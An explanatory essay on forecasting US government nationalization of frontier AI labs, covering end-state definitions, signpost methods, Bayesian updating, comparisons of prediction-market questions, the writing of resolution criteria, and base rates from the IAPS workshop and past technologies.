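# Designing and weighting signposts for forecasts of AI lab nationalization

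## What a nationalization forecast claims and what signposts add

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Their models write software, solve research problems and find security flaws in other people's computer systems, so military and intelligence agencies want access to them and worry about who else might get it. Since about 2024, people who follow the industry have argued over whether governments, especially the US government, will leave this work to private companies.

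Most of the argument concerns three possible end states. Under nationalization, government controls the training and release of frontier models, whether it buys the companies, compels them by law or moves the work into a government lab. Under partnership, the labs stay private and join voluntarily, and government has a standing role in developing or releasing the models. Under an arm's-length arrangement, the labs decide what to train and when to release it, and government is a customer and an ordinary regulator.

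A nationalization forecast gives the probability that the government will nationalize an AI lab, ideally by a stated date. A signpost is an observable development, specified in advance, that should change that probability. For example, a forecaster might write down roughly how much more likely nationalization would become if Congress passed a law giving officials a veto over model releases, then wait to see whether it does.

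### The rival claims

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest forecast in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He reasons from early 2020, when officials dismissed Covid for weeks, then shut the country down and appropriated trillions of dollars within a few more weeks. He expects the government to act as suddenly on AI. The trigger might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs. In his scenario, the labs then agree to merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress pays for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He thinks officials will insist on this because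 no startup can protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and no government will leave a decisive weapon under one chief executive's command.

The forecast covers a wider range of outcomes than it first appears to. Aschenbrenner adds that the project need not be literal nationalization and might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But Boeing is a private company that has the government as a very large customer. If a merged national effort and a set of defense contracts would both fulfill the forecast, it is hard to prove wrong and gives little help to anyone deciding what to prepare for. The forecast also runs until the end of 2028, so nothing that has happened up to December 2026 refutes it.

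*AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a different path. China steals the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from a fictional American lab called OpenBrain. The US government finds out and becomes more involved with the lab, and officials separately want more control over it. This is closer to partnership, though an uneasy one. The theft is also one of the events that Aschenbrenner expects to set off his national project, so a real theft would fit both stories. A forecaster could infer from it that the government was about to do more, but would learn much less about which end state was coming.

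Others expect government control to grow in steps while the labs' ownership stays the same. Some call this soft nationalization, a term that means little unless they specify the controls. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, lists them. In its sequence, the government first gains visibility through mandatory reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. Next comes conditional permission, which gives officials a say over risky deployments and the release of model weights. Classified development work and priority access to hardware and power follow. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these steps disappoint the government, or after a crisis. The reasoning is that a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly, while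 the defense industry already offers a working model of private firms under heavy state influence.

That analysis also names four developments that could push Washington further:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold in areas such as hacking or biology;
- a training run or deployment that regulators learn about too late;
- military dependence on frontier models;
- a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

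These triggers are close to being signposts, but they lack probabilities and dates, and "widely recognized" leaves much room for dispute. The analysis already treats Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, as an early version of the first trigger. A skeptic could reply that the threshold hasn't been crossed, and the wording is too vague to settle the dispute.

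The softest route to government control of AI labs would be the hardest to observe. The 2025 essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes this route as beginning when a couple of officials visit each lab, explain that nothing is official, and ask to follow the company's progress. If control grows this way, there may be little public evidence of it for a long time, and the absence of new laws or agencies would be only weak evidence that the government was not involved.

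Some people expect the labs to stay independent. The essay's writer had met many researchers who were certain that government would not intervene in time to matter, and others equally certain that it would. The first group's claim is about speed, since the state may want control and still be too slow to get it. Other supporters of independence are arguing about what should happen. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues against state control, which is different from predicting that it won't come. He also observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. If so, such calls alone are weak evidence that control is coming.

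Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that AI labs can stay independent of government. They compare a US National Project with a "Light-Touch" world much like the present one. They argue that governments will want more involvement as AI becomes more important militarily and economically, and report that they have seen no credible account of how the light-touch world would stay stable. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development, and they regard the light-touch world as extremely unsafe. They may still be right about its stability, but their preferences are a reason to check whether people with other preferences reach the same judgment.

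Most of these writers expect government to get more involved. They disagree about how far it will go, how fast, and whether the companies will keep the final say over their own models. A new defense contract, or another meeting between officials and chief executives, therefore fits nearly every forecast, and each side can easily read it as confirmation. Writing signposts down beforehand makes that harder, because the forecaster has already committed to what the news would mean.

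### Where signposts come from

Intelligence services worked on this problem long before AI forecasters did. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who spent much of her career on warning of enemy attack, wrote a classified handbook in the early 1970s. A shortened public version appeared in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. Her basic tool was the indicator list, a catalog of steps an adversary would or might take to prepare for war, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward. Analysts compile the list in quiet times so that they know what to look for when reports start to come in. Grabo distinguished an indicator, a step that analysts expect, from an indication, evidence that someone is taking that step.

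The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a short manual of analytic methods published in 2009, applies signposts to political change as well as war. Analysts imagine several futures for, say, an unstable foreign government, and write a separate list of observable events for each. They review the lists regularly and mark what has changed. The separate lists are useful because they help analysts tell the futures apart, which an event that appears on every list can't do.

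Business planners developed a similar approach. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Royal Dutch Shell wrote contrasting scenarios for the oil market so that managers would not rely on a single forecast. Peter Schwartz, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, advised readers of *The Art of the Long View* (1991) to choose indicators as well, so that they could tell early which scenario was unfolding.

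James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, started from the plan instead. They developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990, and Dewar published a book on it in 2002. The planner lists the assumptions a plan rests on and picks out those that are both essential and liable to fail within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, the planner chooses signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show the assumption weakening. The planner also works out what might keep the assumption true and what to do if it fails. For instance, a charity that funds safety research inside private labs assumes that the labs will continue to control their own research. Using Dewar's method, the charity would identify now what the first evidence against that assumption would be.

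Economists also distinguish leading indicators, such as building permits, which tend to rise before the rest of the economy recovers, from lagging ones, such as the average length of unemployment, which often keeps climbing after the recovery has begun. In forecasts about AI labs, a leading indicator is a signpost that tends to appear before the outcome, early enough to act on, while a lagging indicator appears only once the outcome has begun or is beyond doubt. In Aschenbrenner's story, the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs is a leading indicator. The researchers' move to a secure site is a lagging one, and anyone who waits for it will be nearly certain of the outcome but have no time left to prepare.

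### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

A list of signposts doesn't show how far each one should shift a forecast. Forecasters can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds.

Suppose a forecaster gives nationalization a probability of 10%. This is the prior, the probability before the new evidence. In odds it is 1 to 9, one chance for and nine against. Now a sign appears that is three times likelier if nationalization is coming than if it isn't. That figure of three is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a development is under one end state than under another. The rule is:

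new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

So odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%.

Counting cases shows why this works. Suppose nationalization happens in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. The sign appears in 60% of those 100 and in 20% of the other 900, the same ratio of three. It therefore appears in 60 futures with nationalization and 180 without. Of the 240 futures with the sign, 60 lead to nationalization, again 25%.

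The 60% is the chance of seeing the sign if nationalization happens, and the 25% is the chance of nationalization if the sign appears. The two are easy to confuse, and an unlikely outcome can remain unlikely even after a sign that looks strong. The sign's absence is also evidence. If the forecaster's deadline passes without the sign, 40 futures with nationalization remain and 720 without, so the probability of nationalization falls to about 5%.

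The forecaster needs a separate estimate for each of the three end states. The figures below are invented but are consistent with the example so far.

| End state | Probability before | Chance of the sign | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 10% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| Partnership | 50% | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| Arm's length | 40% | 10% | 4% | 17% |

Each product is the first column times the second. The products add up to 24%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of nationalization has more than doubled. Partnership is still the most likely outcome, and its probability has also risen. A fall in the probability of arm's length offsets both increases.

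The ratio of three and the starting 10% come from past cases and judgment, not from the rule, and people will differ on both. A second forecaster who starts at 50% and accepts the same ratio ends at 75%. The two still disagree after seeing the sign, but both have multiplied their odds by three. If one of them thinks the ratio should have been one and a half, they have something fairly specific to argue about.

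### US policy in December 2026

The frontier labs remain in private hands after a year of disputes over military use and model releases. On September 29 the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced a voluntary accord with leading technology companies. The vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted in early December that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, even as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that government should have authority to block training or releases. Official involvement is growing, however. President Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump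 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. By June, both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders had shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). The federal government already holds stakes in 41 companies by the Cato Institute's count, and Trump has reportedly considered adding the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the holdings described in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* is in a frontier lab. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights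 on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus yet on what a federal AI law should contain.

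## Defining the end states and writing questions that can be resolved

People use the word nationalization loosely, so a probability of nationalization means little until the forecaster has said which events would count. In June 2026, Trump said that the federal government might take equity in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A few weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Some people would call that partial nationalization, although a 5% stake on its own would leave the labs at arm's length because it would not let officials decide what a lab trains or releases.

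### How far the published forecasts differ

Several groups have published probabilities. Metaculus pools the estimates of volunteers, people on Manifold bet play money, and Kalshi runs markets in real money.

Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* asks whether that group will be part of a nationalized organization. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), contributed by a small user community, separates "soft" from "hard" nationalization. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* asks the same question and has full written criteria. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* covers federal "ownership or control" of a major lab. *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US?*, also on Manifold, resolves according to what news networks or the government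 call the event. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* tracks the price of another Manifold question but doesn't list its criteria.

At a 2025 workshop, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked eleven forecasters and policy experts about several kinds of government project. It published their answers in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. Kalshi traders have bet on whether the government will hold at least 1% of both OpenAI and Anthropic before January 20, 2029, when the next president takes office.

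| Source | Event | Probability | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First AGI comes from a nationalized organization | 12% | Dec 2024 | 69 |
| Metaculus | First AGI comes from a government project | 11% | Oct 2026 | 97 |
| Manifold | Top US lab nationalized by 2030 | 42% | Feb 2025 | not shown |
| CoinRithm | The same Manifold question | 65% | June 2026 | 39 |
| Metaculus | Any frontier company before 2030 | 75% soft, 40% hard | opened Dec 2024 | 2 |
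| Manifold | Any frontier company before 2030 | 78% soft, 47% hard | Sept 2025 | 9 |
| Manifold | US "ownership or control" of a major lab before 2029 | 23% | Sept 2025 | 9 |
| IAPS workshop | Private lab transferred to government partway through a decisive project | 4% | 2025 | 11 |
| Kalshi | Federal stake of 1% or more in both OpenAI and Anthropic before January 20, 2029 | about 48% | Aug 2026 | not shown |

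These numbers range from 4% to 78%, and much of the spread comes from wording. The best evidence is the Manifold question on soft and hard nationalization, because the same small group priced both definitions at once. In January 2025, the market price was 78% for soft nationalization and 45% for hard. By September, soft was still at 78% and hard had risen to 47%. Neither forecast had changed by more than two points in eight months, yet the two were still 31 points apart. With only nine traders, though, the prices may have barely changed because hardly anyone was trading.

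The written criteria explain most of that gap. Hard nationalization requires majority ownership and voting rights, or comprehensive control, such as the government appointing the executives and owning all the research. Soft nationalization requires at least one control in each of two categories out of three (management, operations and finance). If Congress imposed cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry standard and made labs share profits with the Treasury, the soft question would resolve Yes, even if the labs still decided what to train and when to release it.

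The probability on the question about a top US lab rose from 42% to 65% in sixteen months. Part of that rise may be a real response to events. But Trump was talking about equity stakes in the same month as the later reading, and without resolution criteria it is hard to know whether traders had come to expect a takeover or had started to count milder steps as nationalization.

A question's conditions also limit what its forecast covers. The title of the Metaculus question about the first AGI doesn't specify a country or a deadline, and the question covers only the group that gets there first. The US government could seize OpenAI a week after AGI arrived, or seize it in 2028 and then lose the race to Google, and neither event would count. In October 2026 the Metaculus community's median date for the launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project toward AGI was February 2028, but the community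 gave a government project only an 11% chance of building AGI first. These forecasts are compatible because a national project can start and still be overtaken. The 4% workshop figure from IAPS assumes that the US develops a certain very capable system by the end of 2035. A forecaster who thinks that 70% likely would count the 4% as 2.8 percentage points, then add a separate estimate for nationalization in the other 30% of futures.

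Some of the categories overlap. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that a government project would build the first AGI. Two months later, they gave 12% to a nationalized organization, although most people would call a nationalized lab's work a government project. They also gave 89% to a for-profit corporation, on a separate page. The six options on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) added up to 106%. A company under federal control could still be a for-profit corporation, and the titles don't rule out two of these questions resolving Yes together.

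The questions' deadlines differ by more than their titles suggest. The Manifold question about a top lab "by 2030" stays open until January 1, 2031, a year longer than the soft-and-hard question. Prices also rise less with longer deadlines than they should. In February 2025, Manifold listed US nationalization by 2030 at 42%, and nationalization by either the US or the UK by 2035 at 45%. A steady yearly risk that adds up to 42% over six years would reach about 63% over eleven, even without the UK. The small difference seems more likely to come from different small groups of traders setting the two prices than from a belief that nearly all the risk falls before 2031.

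Thin participation makes all of this worse. The community question on Metaculus had gained one forecaster by June 2026, for a total of three. Real-money markets help little when people trade so little on them. In July 2026, Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in* showed a 20% chance of a federal stake in Anthropic, after a drop of 24.5 points. People had traded only about $1,000 in that market, so one person changing their mind could have caused the drop.

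### The IAPS test and its five forms

The IAPS report avoids the word nationalization in its main question and asks about a project led by the US government to develop AIR-10, its name for a model that speeds up AI research tenfold. Under the report's definition, the government must decide whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and it must acquire the final model so that it can choose how or whether to deploy it. Formal authority is enough, so officials don't have to pick the training data. A contractor can also keep a copy of the model.

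Such a project can take five forms:

- **Consortium:** the government coordinates two or more labs, public or private, in one project, and may merge them.
- **Government lab:** one lab does the work from start to finish, and a government agency owns most of it or officials make up most of its board or management.
- **Nationalization:** a private lab begins the project and a single government lab completes it. The whole company might move across, or only the project team, or only the model weights.
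- **Private contractor:** one private lab agrees to a contract and does the work itself.
- **Legal compulsion:** the government forces one private lab to do the work, for instance under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prioritize or compel production for national defense.

Nationalization has a far narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. If the government bought OpenAI the day before the decisive training run, that would count as a government lab. If it seized two companies and made them work together, that would count as a consortium.

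The workshop's participants gave 14% to a consortium, 9% to a private contractor, 4% to a government lab, 4% to nationalization and 3% to legal compulsion, a total of 34%. From the same forecasts, one journalist could accurately report a 4% chance of nationalization. Another could report 11% by counting every case in which a single lab works under public ownership or compulsion. A third could report 25% by also counting consortiums, on the view that the labs would have little choice about joining.

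The report also describes two cases of heavy government involvement that fail its test. In the first, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can force the company to stop, but the president never steps in, and the company trains and deploys the model as it likes. This case fails because the government doesn't acquire the model. In the second, the government has no part in training, but a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with certain features, such as military uses. This case fails because the government acquires the model without having controlled its development, though a case that combined both arrangements could pass.

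These examples are useful because the press would report either one as a federal takeover. But the test has a weakness when a government acquires a copy of a model. The government can deploy that copy, but the company may still be free to sell the same model to everyone else. Officials would then lead the project by the IAPS definition without controlling release, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about who gets access to a dangerous model.

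### Splitting control into parts

A forecaster can avoid this problem by treating control as several separate powers. Five cover most disputed cases: ownership, authority over training, authority over release, custody of the weights, and access to the models. A government or the public often holds one of these without the others. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals to give citizens non-voting shares in AI companies, and others to give governments golden shares, which carry a veto when public safety is at risk. Citizens might own a fifth of a company through non-voting shares and have no say in its decisions, while a golden share worth a dollar might let a government stop a product launch.

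Each power needs a threshold, and it should be one that an outsider could check.

| Power | Below the threshold | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Minority or non-voting shares | Most of the votes, or the right to appoint most of the board |
| Authority over training | Officials receive reports, or can halt a run | Officials can both start and stop a frontier training run |
| Authority over release | Officials advise, or can block a launch | Officials decide whether, when and to whom the model goes out |
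| Custody of weights | Only the company can run the model | Government holds a copy it can run without the company's permission |
| Access | The company invites officials to test | The law entitles officials to test or use the model |

Another forecaster might reasonably set some of these thresholds lower, but it should still be clear whether the present situation crosses them. Under a June 2026 order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The September accord is voluntary too (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). Neither arrangement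 crosses any threshold in the table. If early testing counted as a standing government role in releasing models, partnership would have begun in June, and it would be pointless to ask whether it will happen.

### Giving every case one end state

The probabilities of the three end states can add up to 100% only if every possible arrangement belongs to exactly one of them. The simplest way to guarantee this is to ask about each lab in a fixed order, and stop at the first Yes:

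1. Can officials, through ownership or law, decide on both training and release without the lab's agreement? If so, the end state is nationalization.
2. Has the lab voluntarily given officials a standing say in training or release decisions? If so, it is partnership.
3. Everything else is arm's length.

Custody and access don't appear in this sequence. They are worth tracking as signposts, because each could change well before authority does.

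A law that lets officials veto a model's release is hard to classify, but it fits best under arm's length, as a strong form of ordinary regulation. It isn't partnership, because the companies haven't volunteered, and it isn't nationalization, because officials can stop a model but can't order one. Drug regulators have a similar power, and few people would say that they run the drug companies. Counting a veto as nationalization would also prevent forecasters from using it as an early warning of nationalization. Anyone who thinks a veto is too strong to count as arm's length can add a fourth end state for licensing, as long as they do so before making any forecast.

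The government might also take one lab and leave the others alone, and published forecasts imply very different views of how likely that is. In September 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of hard nationalization at 21% for OpenAI, 25% for Anthropic, 19% for Google DeepMind, 31% for xAI and 39% for at least one other firm. Those add up to 135%, so traders expected an average of 1.35 of the five entries to resolve Yes. They put the chance of any nationalization at 47%, so the average in futures where it happens is 1.35 ÷ 0.47, or nearly three entries. For the two forecasters on Metaculus, the entries add up to 53% and the chance of any nationalization is 40%, which gives an average of about 1.3. If nationalization happened, the Manifold traders in effect expected the government to take over the industry, while the Metaculus pair expected it to take over one company. The headline figures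 of 47% and 40% look similar and hide this difference, though both samples are tiny.

It is therefore best to classify each lab separately, from a list fixed when the question opens. The headline question can be whether any lab on the list is nationalized, and a companion question can be whether most of them are. A charity that funds safety research at Anthropic, for example, needs the answer for Anthropic and might learn very little from the answer to the headline question.

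### Deciding who settles the answer

A question also needs a source that settles it. Manifold's question about the year of the first nationalization resolves Yes if leading news networks or the government use that word for what happened. This is easy to check, but it means forecasters are predicting word choice. A reader of *Will the US experience a constitutional crisis*, a discussion of a market that relied on Wikipedia, objected that the market was partly about Wikipedia's policies. Another replied that the trend was still informative as long as those policies stayed the same. That defense is fair in general but weaker here, because the administration could easily call a takeover something else. In September 2026 the president had already ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

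Statutes, executive orders in the Federal Register, court records and securities filings are safer sources for resolving a question because they show the terms of an arrangement. News reports can fill gaps if the question uses them only to establish those terms and ignores the label they give the arrangement. The Kalshi rules reproduced in Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?* are a good model of this. They define a stake as direct equity, voting shares or equivalent interests, exclude loans and bonds, and name the news organizations that can verify one.

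No question wording covers every case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market that depended partly on whether Iran's supreme leader was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and asks whether being stuck in an elevator during a meeting would count. At Kalshi, a staff member decides such cases. For a private forecast, two or three people named in advance can decide them.

Secret nationalization is harder to resolve because no public source could settle the question on time if officials took control under a classified order. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* handled a similar problem by asking about the declaration and dating the event from the announcement rather than from the claimed achievement. A nationalization question can do the same, but its answer then covers only public nationalization.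 A forecaster who thinks secret control is likely should keep a second, higher probability that includes it.

### Turning a bad question into a good one

Consider "Will the US nationalize a top AI lab by 2030?" It doesn't define nationalize or top, the deadline could fall at either end of 2030, and nobody has the job of deciding. With the thresholds above, a first draft might be:

> Will the US federal government gain authority over both training and release of frontier models at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029?

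The way to find the faults in a draft is to try it on cases that could plausibly happen.

**A minority stake.** In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, as Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) recounted. The same deal with OpenAI would give officials no authority over training or release, so the draft would resolve No. Kalshi's question about stakes before 2027 would resolve Yes, and so would Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta*, which lists an Intel-style deal as a clear case. Those two questions would resolve differently under Altman's plan, because Kalshi's rules count shares held by a sovereign wealth fund, whereas the writer of the Manifold question was unsure about complex ownership and would not count the government as a limited partner in a fund. The draft passes this test because its resolution depends on authority,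 whatever the size of the holding.

With **a DPA order**, the president might require a lab to fill an existing government contract before its other orders. IAPS would still class that lab as a private contractor, because it signed willingly, and the draft question would resolve No. A Manifold question that counts either a takeover of OpenAI or any use of the DPA on the company by mid-2030 would presumably resolve Yes. It stood at 31% in February 2025. Alternatively, the president might force a lab to accept a contract to train a new model and hand it over. IAPS would class that as legal compulsion. But if the lab builds one specialized model for the Pentagon and keeps releasing its best models as before, the draft doesn't make clear whether officials have gained authority over "frontier models". The draft should require that authority to cover the company's most capable model.

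Threats further complicate resolution. In November 2026 Pentagon leaders reportedly considered using the DPA as leverage to make Nvidia bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relayed the Washington Post's account, which relied on three unnamed people and which a Pentagon official denied. The law offers no clear way to install an executive, but one official said it could force the company to shift production toward military projects. If a lab signed a contract under a similar threat, IAPS would treat the contract as voluntary. A question that relies on documents has to do the same, because the pressure leaves little public trace, so some outcomes that resolve as partnership will be less voluntary than they appear.

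**A merged consortium.** In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the labs merge more or less voluntarily into a national project. IAPS would count this as a government-led project if officials controlled development and acquired the model. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* counts a forced merger of labs, and also any single AI project with $10 billion or more of government investment, so it would very likely resolve Yes whether or not the merger was forced. If OpenAI dissolved into a new body, a literal reader of the draft could say that nothing had happened "at OpenAI". A clause about successors fixes this. The draft also doesn't distinguish a voluntary merger from a compelled one. The easiest sign of consent to check is whether a company could leave and take its models with it.

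The revised question reads:

> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029, will the US federal government gain authority over both the training and the release of the most capable model at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind?

It comes with these rules:

- Officials must be able to start and stop training, and to decide whether, when and to whom the model goes out, without the company's agreement. They don't have to use the power.
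- The authority must come from majority voting control, from a transfer of the lab or its model to a government lab, or from a law or order that binds the company against its will.
- An arrangement that the company can leave on notice, keeping its weights, doesn't count.
- Each named lab includes any successor, merged or not, that inherits most of its staff and intellectual property.
- Statutes, the Federal Register, court records and securities filings settle the answer. Where they are silent, Reuters and Associated Press reports of the terms settle it, and three people named in advance rule on disputes.
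- If the facts are still unclear on March 31, 2030, the answer is No.

As written, the question resolves Yes even if officials give up the authority before the deadline. A forecaster who cares about lasting control should instead ask whether the authority is in force on a particular date.

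## Setting starting probabilities from past technologies and past takeovers

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, which a forecaster should set before reading any signposts. The usual choice is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. Those cases are called the reference class.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. The textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* gives the example of whether Joe Biden, 288 days into his presidency, would finish his term. In 49 of the 53 earlier cases in which a president had lasted that long, he finished the term, which gives about 92%. Actuarial tables for a 78-year-old gave about 85%. Both methods are sound, but the risk of not finishing is nearly twice as high with the second (15%) as with the first (8%).

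The choice of reference class matters far more for AI labs. A forecaster can ask who built earlier technologies of similar importance, or how often the US government has taken over private businesses, and the two questions lead to very different starting probabilities.

### The IAPS workshop

The fullest attempt to start from past technologies is the IAPS workshop that Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney describe in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. They listed 82 potential participants and invited 26, of whom 11 attended a three-hour online session. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of AI companies.

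The session followed a protocol called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Participants wrote their own probabilities and reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then read everyone's answers, labeled with pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and gave final numbers, which the researchers averaged. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, but it doesn't require a consensus. The researchers thought a single agreed number would give a false sense of certainty on a question this hard.

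The main question was how likely a government-led project would be to build and acquire the first AIR-10, a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, if someone in the US developed it by the end of 2035. For comparison, the researchers classified 35 past US innovations as government-led or private and sorted them into five reference classes.

| Reference class | Which cases belong | Government-led |
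|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies with many uses that spread through the whole economy | 40% |
| Ambitious STEM projects | Difficult technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Past AI | US models with over 1,000 citations that the research group Epoch AI rates as historically significant | 23% |

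There is an argument for each class. Companies can profit from a general-purpose technology, so they have good reason to build it themselves. When a project is very hard and the payoff uncertain, private investors may leave it to government. Past AI is the closest match in subject, and private companies may keep the lead because they already have it.

Participants could also weight the classes with an interactive tool. With equal weights, it gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The tool uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then adds up the effects for a technology that has all five features. Its result therefore differs from the simple average of the five shares, which is 52%.

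The participants' average forecast was much lower, at 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Of the five forms described in the previous section, the participants as a whole thought a consortium was the most likely, at 14%.

The participants who saw the historical data ended 25 points below the historical figure, although eight of the eleven said the data had raised their estimates. Four thought the government would prefer to support private developers, either from free-market principle or because it lacks expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. Three expected officials to acquire a model only after a company had finished it and its importance was obvious. One doubted that AIR-10 would catch officials' attention, and another doubted that the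 government would spend enough to compete. But three participants said that competition with China could force the government to act.

The first of these reasons lowers the chance of government control itself. The arguments about timing mostly lower the chance of passing the IAPS test, which doesn't count a lab that the government seizes after it has finished AIR-10. The 34% is therefore somewhat too low as a starting point for state control in general.

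The participants' reasons for ranking the five forms are also useful. Four participants thought a consortium was more likely because the government wouldn't want to pick a winner, and one pointed out that coordinating labs might take few government resources. Government labs scored low because they are far behind in talent and computing power. Two participants thought legal compulsion was unnecessary because companies are already trying to build what officials would order them to build. The only argument for nationalization was that a sudden disaster might make officials want to act fast. The arguments against it were a hostile political climate, the chance that key staff would resign, and the difficulty of knowing midway through a training run that the run will matter.

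### Testing the technology classes

The five classes overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. If each innovation counts simply as government-led or not, the smallest whole numbers that produce the published percentages are 2 of 5, 5 of 8, 4 of 7, 7 of 9 and 3 of 13. The class sizes therefore add up to at least 42, but there are only 35 innovations, so some must belong to more than one class. That is reasonable, because a single technology can be both dual-use and general-purpose. But it means that the three classes near or above 60% may partly reflect the same few projects.

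The regression also has to extrapolate. In today's economy, 0.1% of GDP is about $30 billion, and no AI model famous enough to be in the historical data cost close to that much. The tool therefore predicts the outcome for a combination of features that none of its cases had, by assuming that the features' effects add up. This is part of the reason the interval is wide.

Another worry is that some cases, such as the atomic bomb and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, come from decades when the US government funded a great deal of advanced research out of fear of an enemy. One participant noted that government-led projects have been rarer since. Dropping the older cases would leave only a handful in some classes, because there are only 35 in all. It might also be a mistake, since anyone who expects rivalry with China to resemble the Cold War would want to keep them. I'd rather keep them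 and give them a lower weight.

 

The megaproject class has the highest share and may be the least relevant today. The researchers included it because government can usually outspend any single company, but the largest technology companies now finance huge data centers themselves. The workshop's participants thought, however, that a national security shock could make Congress willing to outspend the industry. Without megaprojects, the simple average falls from 52% to 46%. If past AI gets half the weight and the other four classes share the rest, the average falls to 41%. Both figures are still above the participants' 34%.

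Past technologies are also hard to classify as private or governmental, because an innovation has no single moment of invention. Two bicycle makers built the first airplane privately, but military orders later paid for much of the industry's growth. AI labs may follow a similar path, and a share based only on who built the first version would leave out the later military funding.

### Counting actual takeovers

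The technology classes show who led a project, but nationalization usually means that the government takes over an existing business. The most convenient source on such takeovers is Thomas Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917-2009*. It includes federal cases with a clear shift in ownership, control or both. This fits the definition of nationalization used here, under which a shift in control alone is enough.

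Hanna is sympathetic to public ownership and wrote his history to show that the government could take over fossil fuel companies, so he may include cases that only loosely count as takeovers. He also calls the history illustrative, so it may omit other cases.

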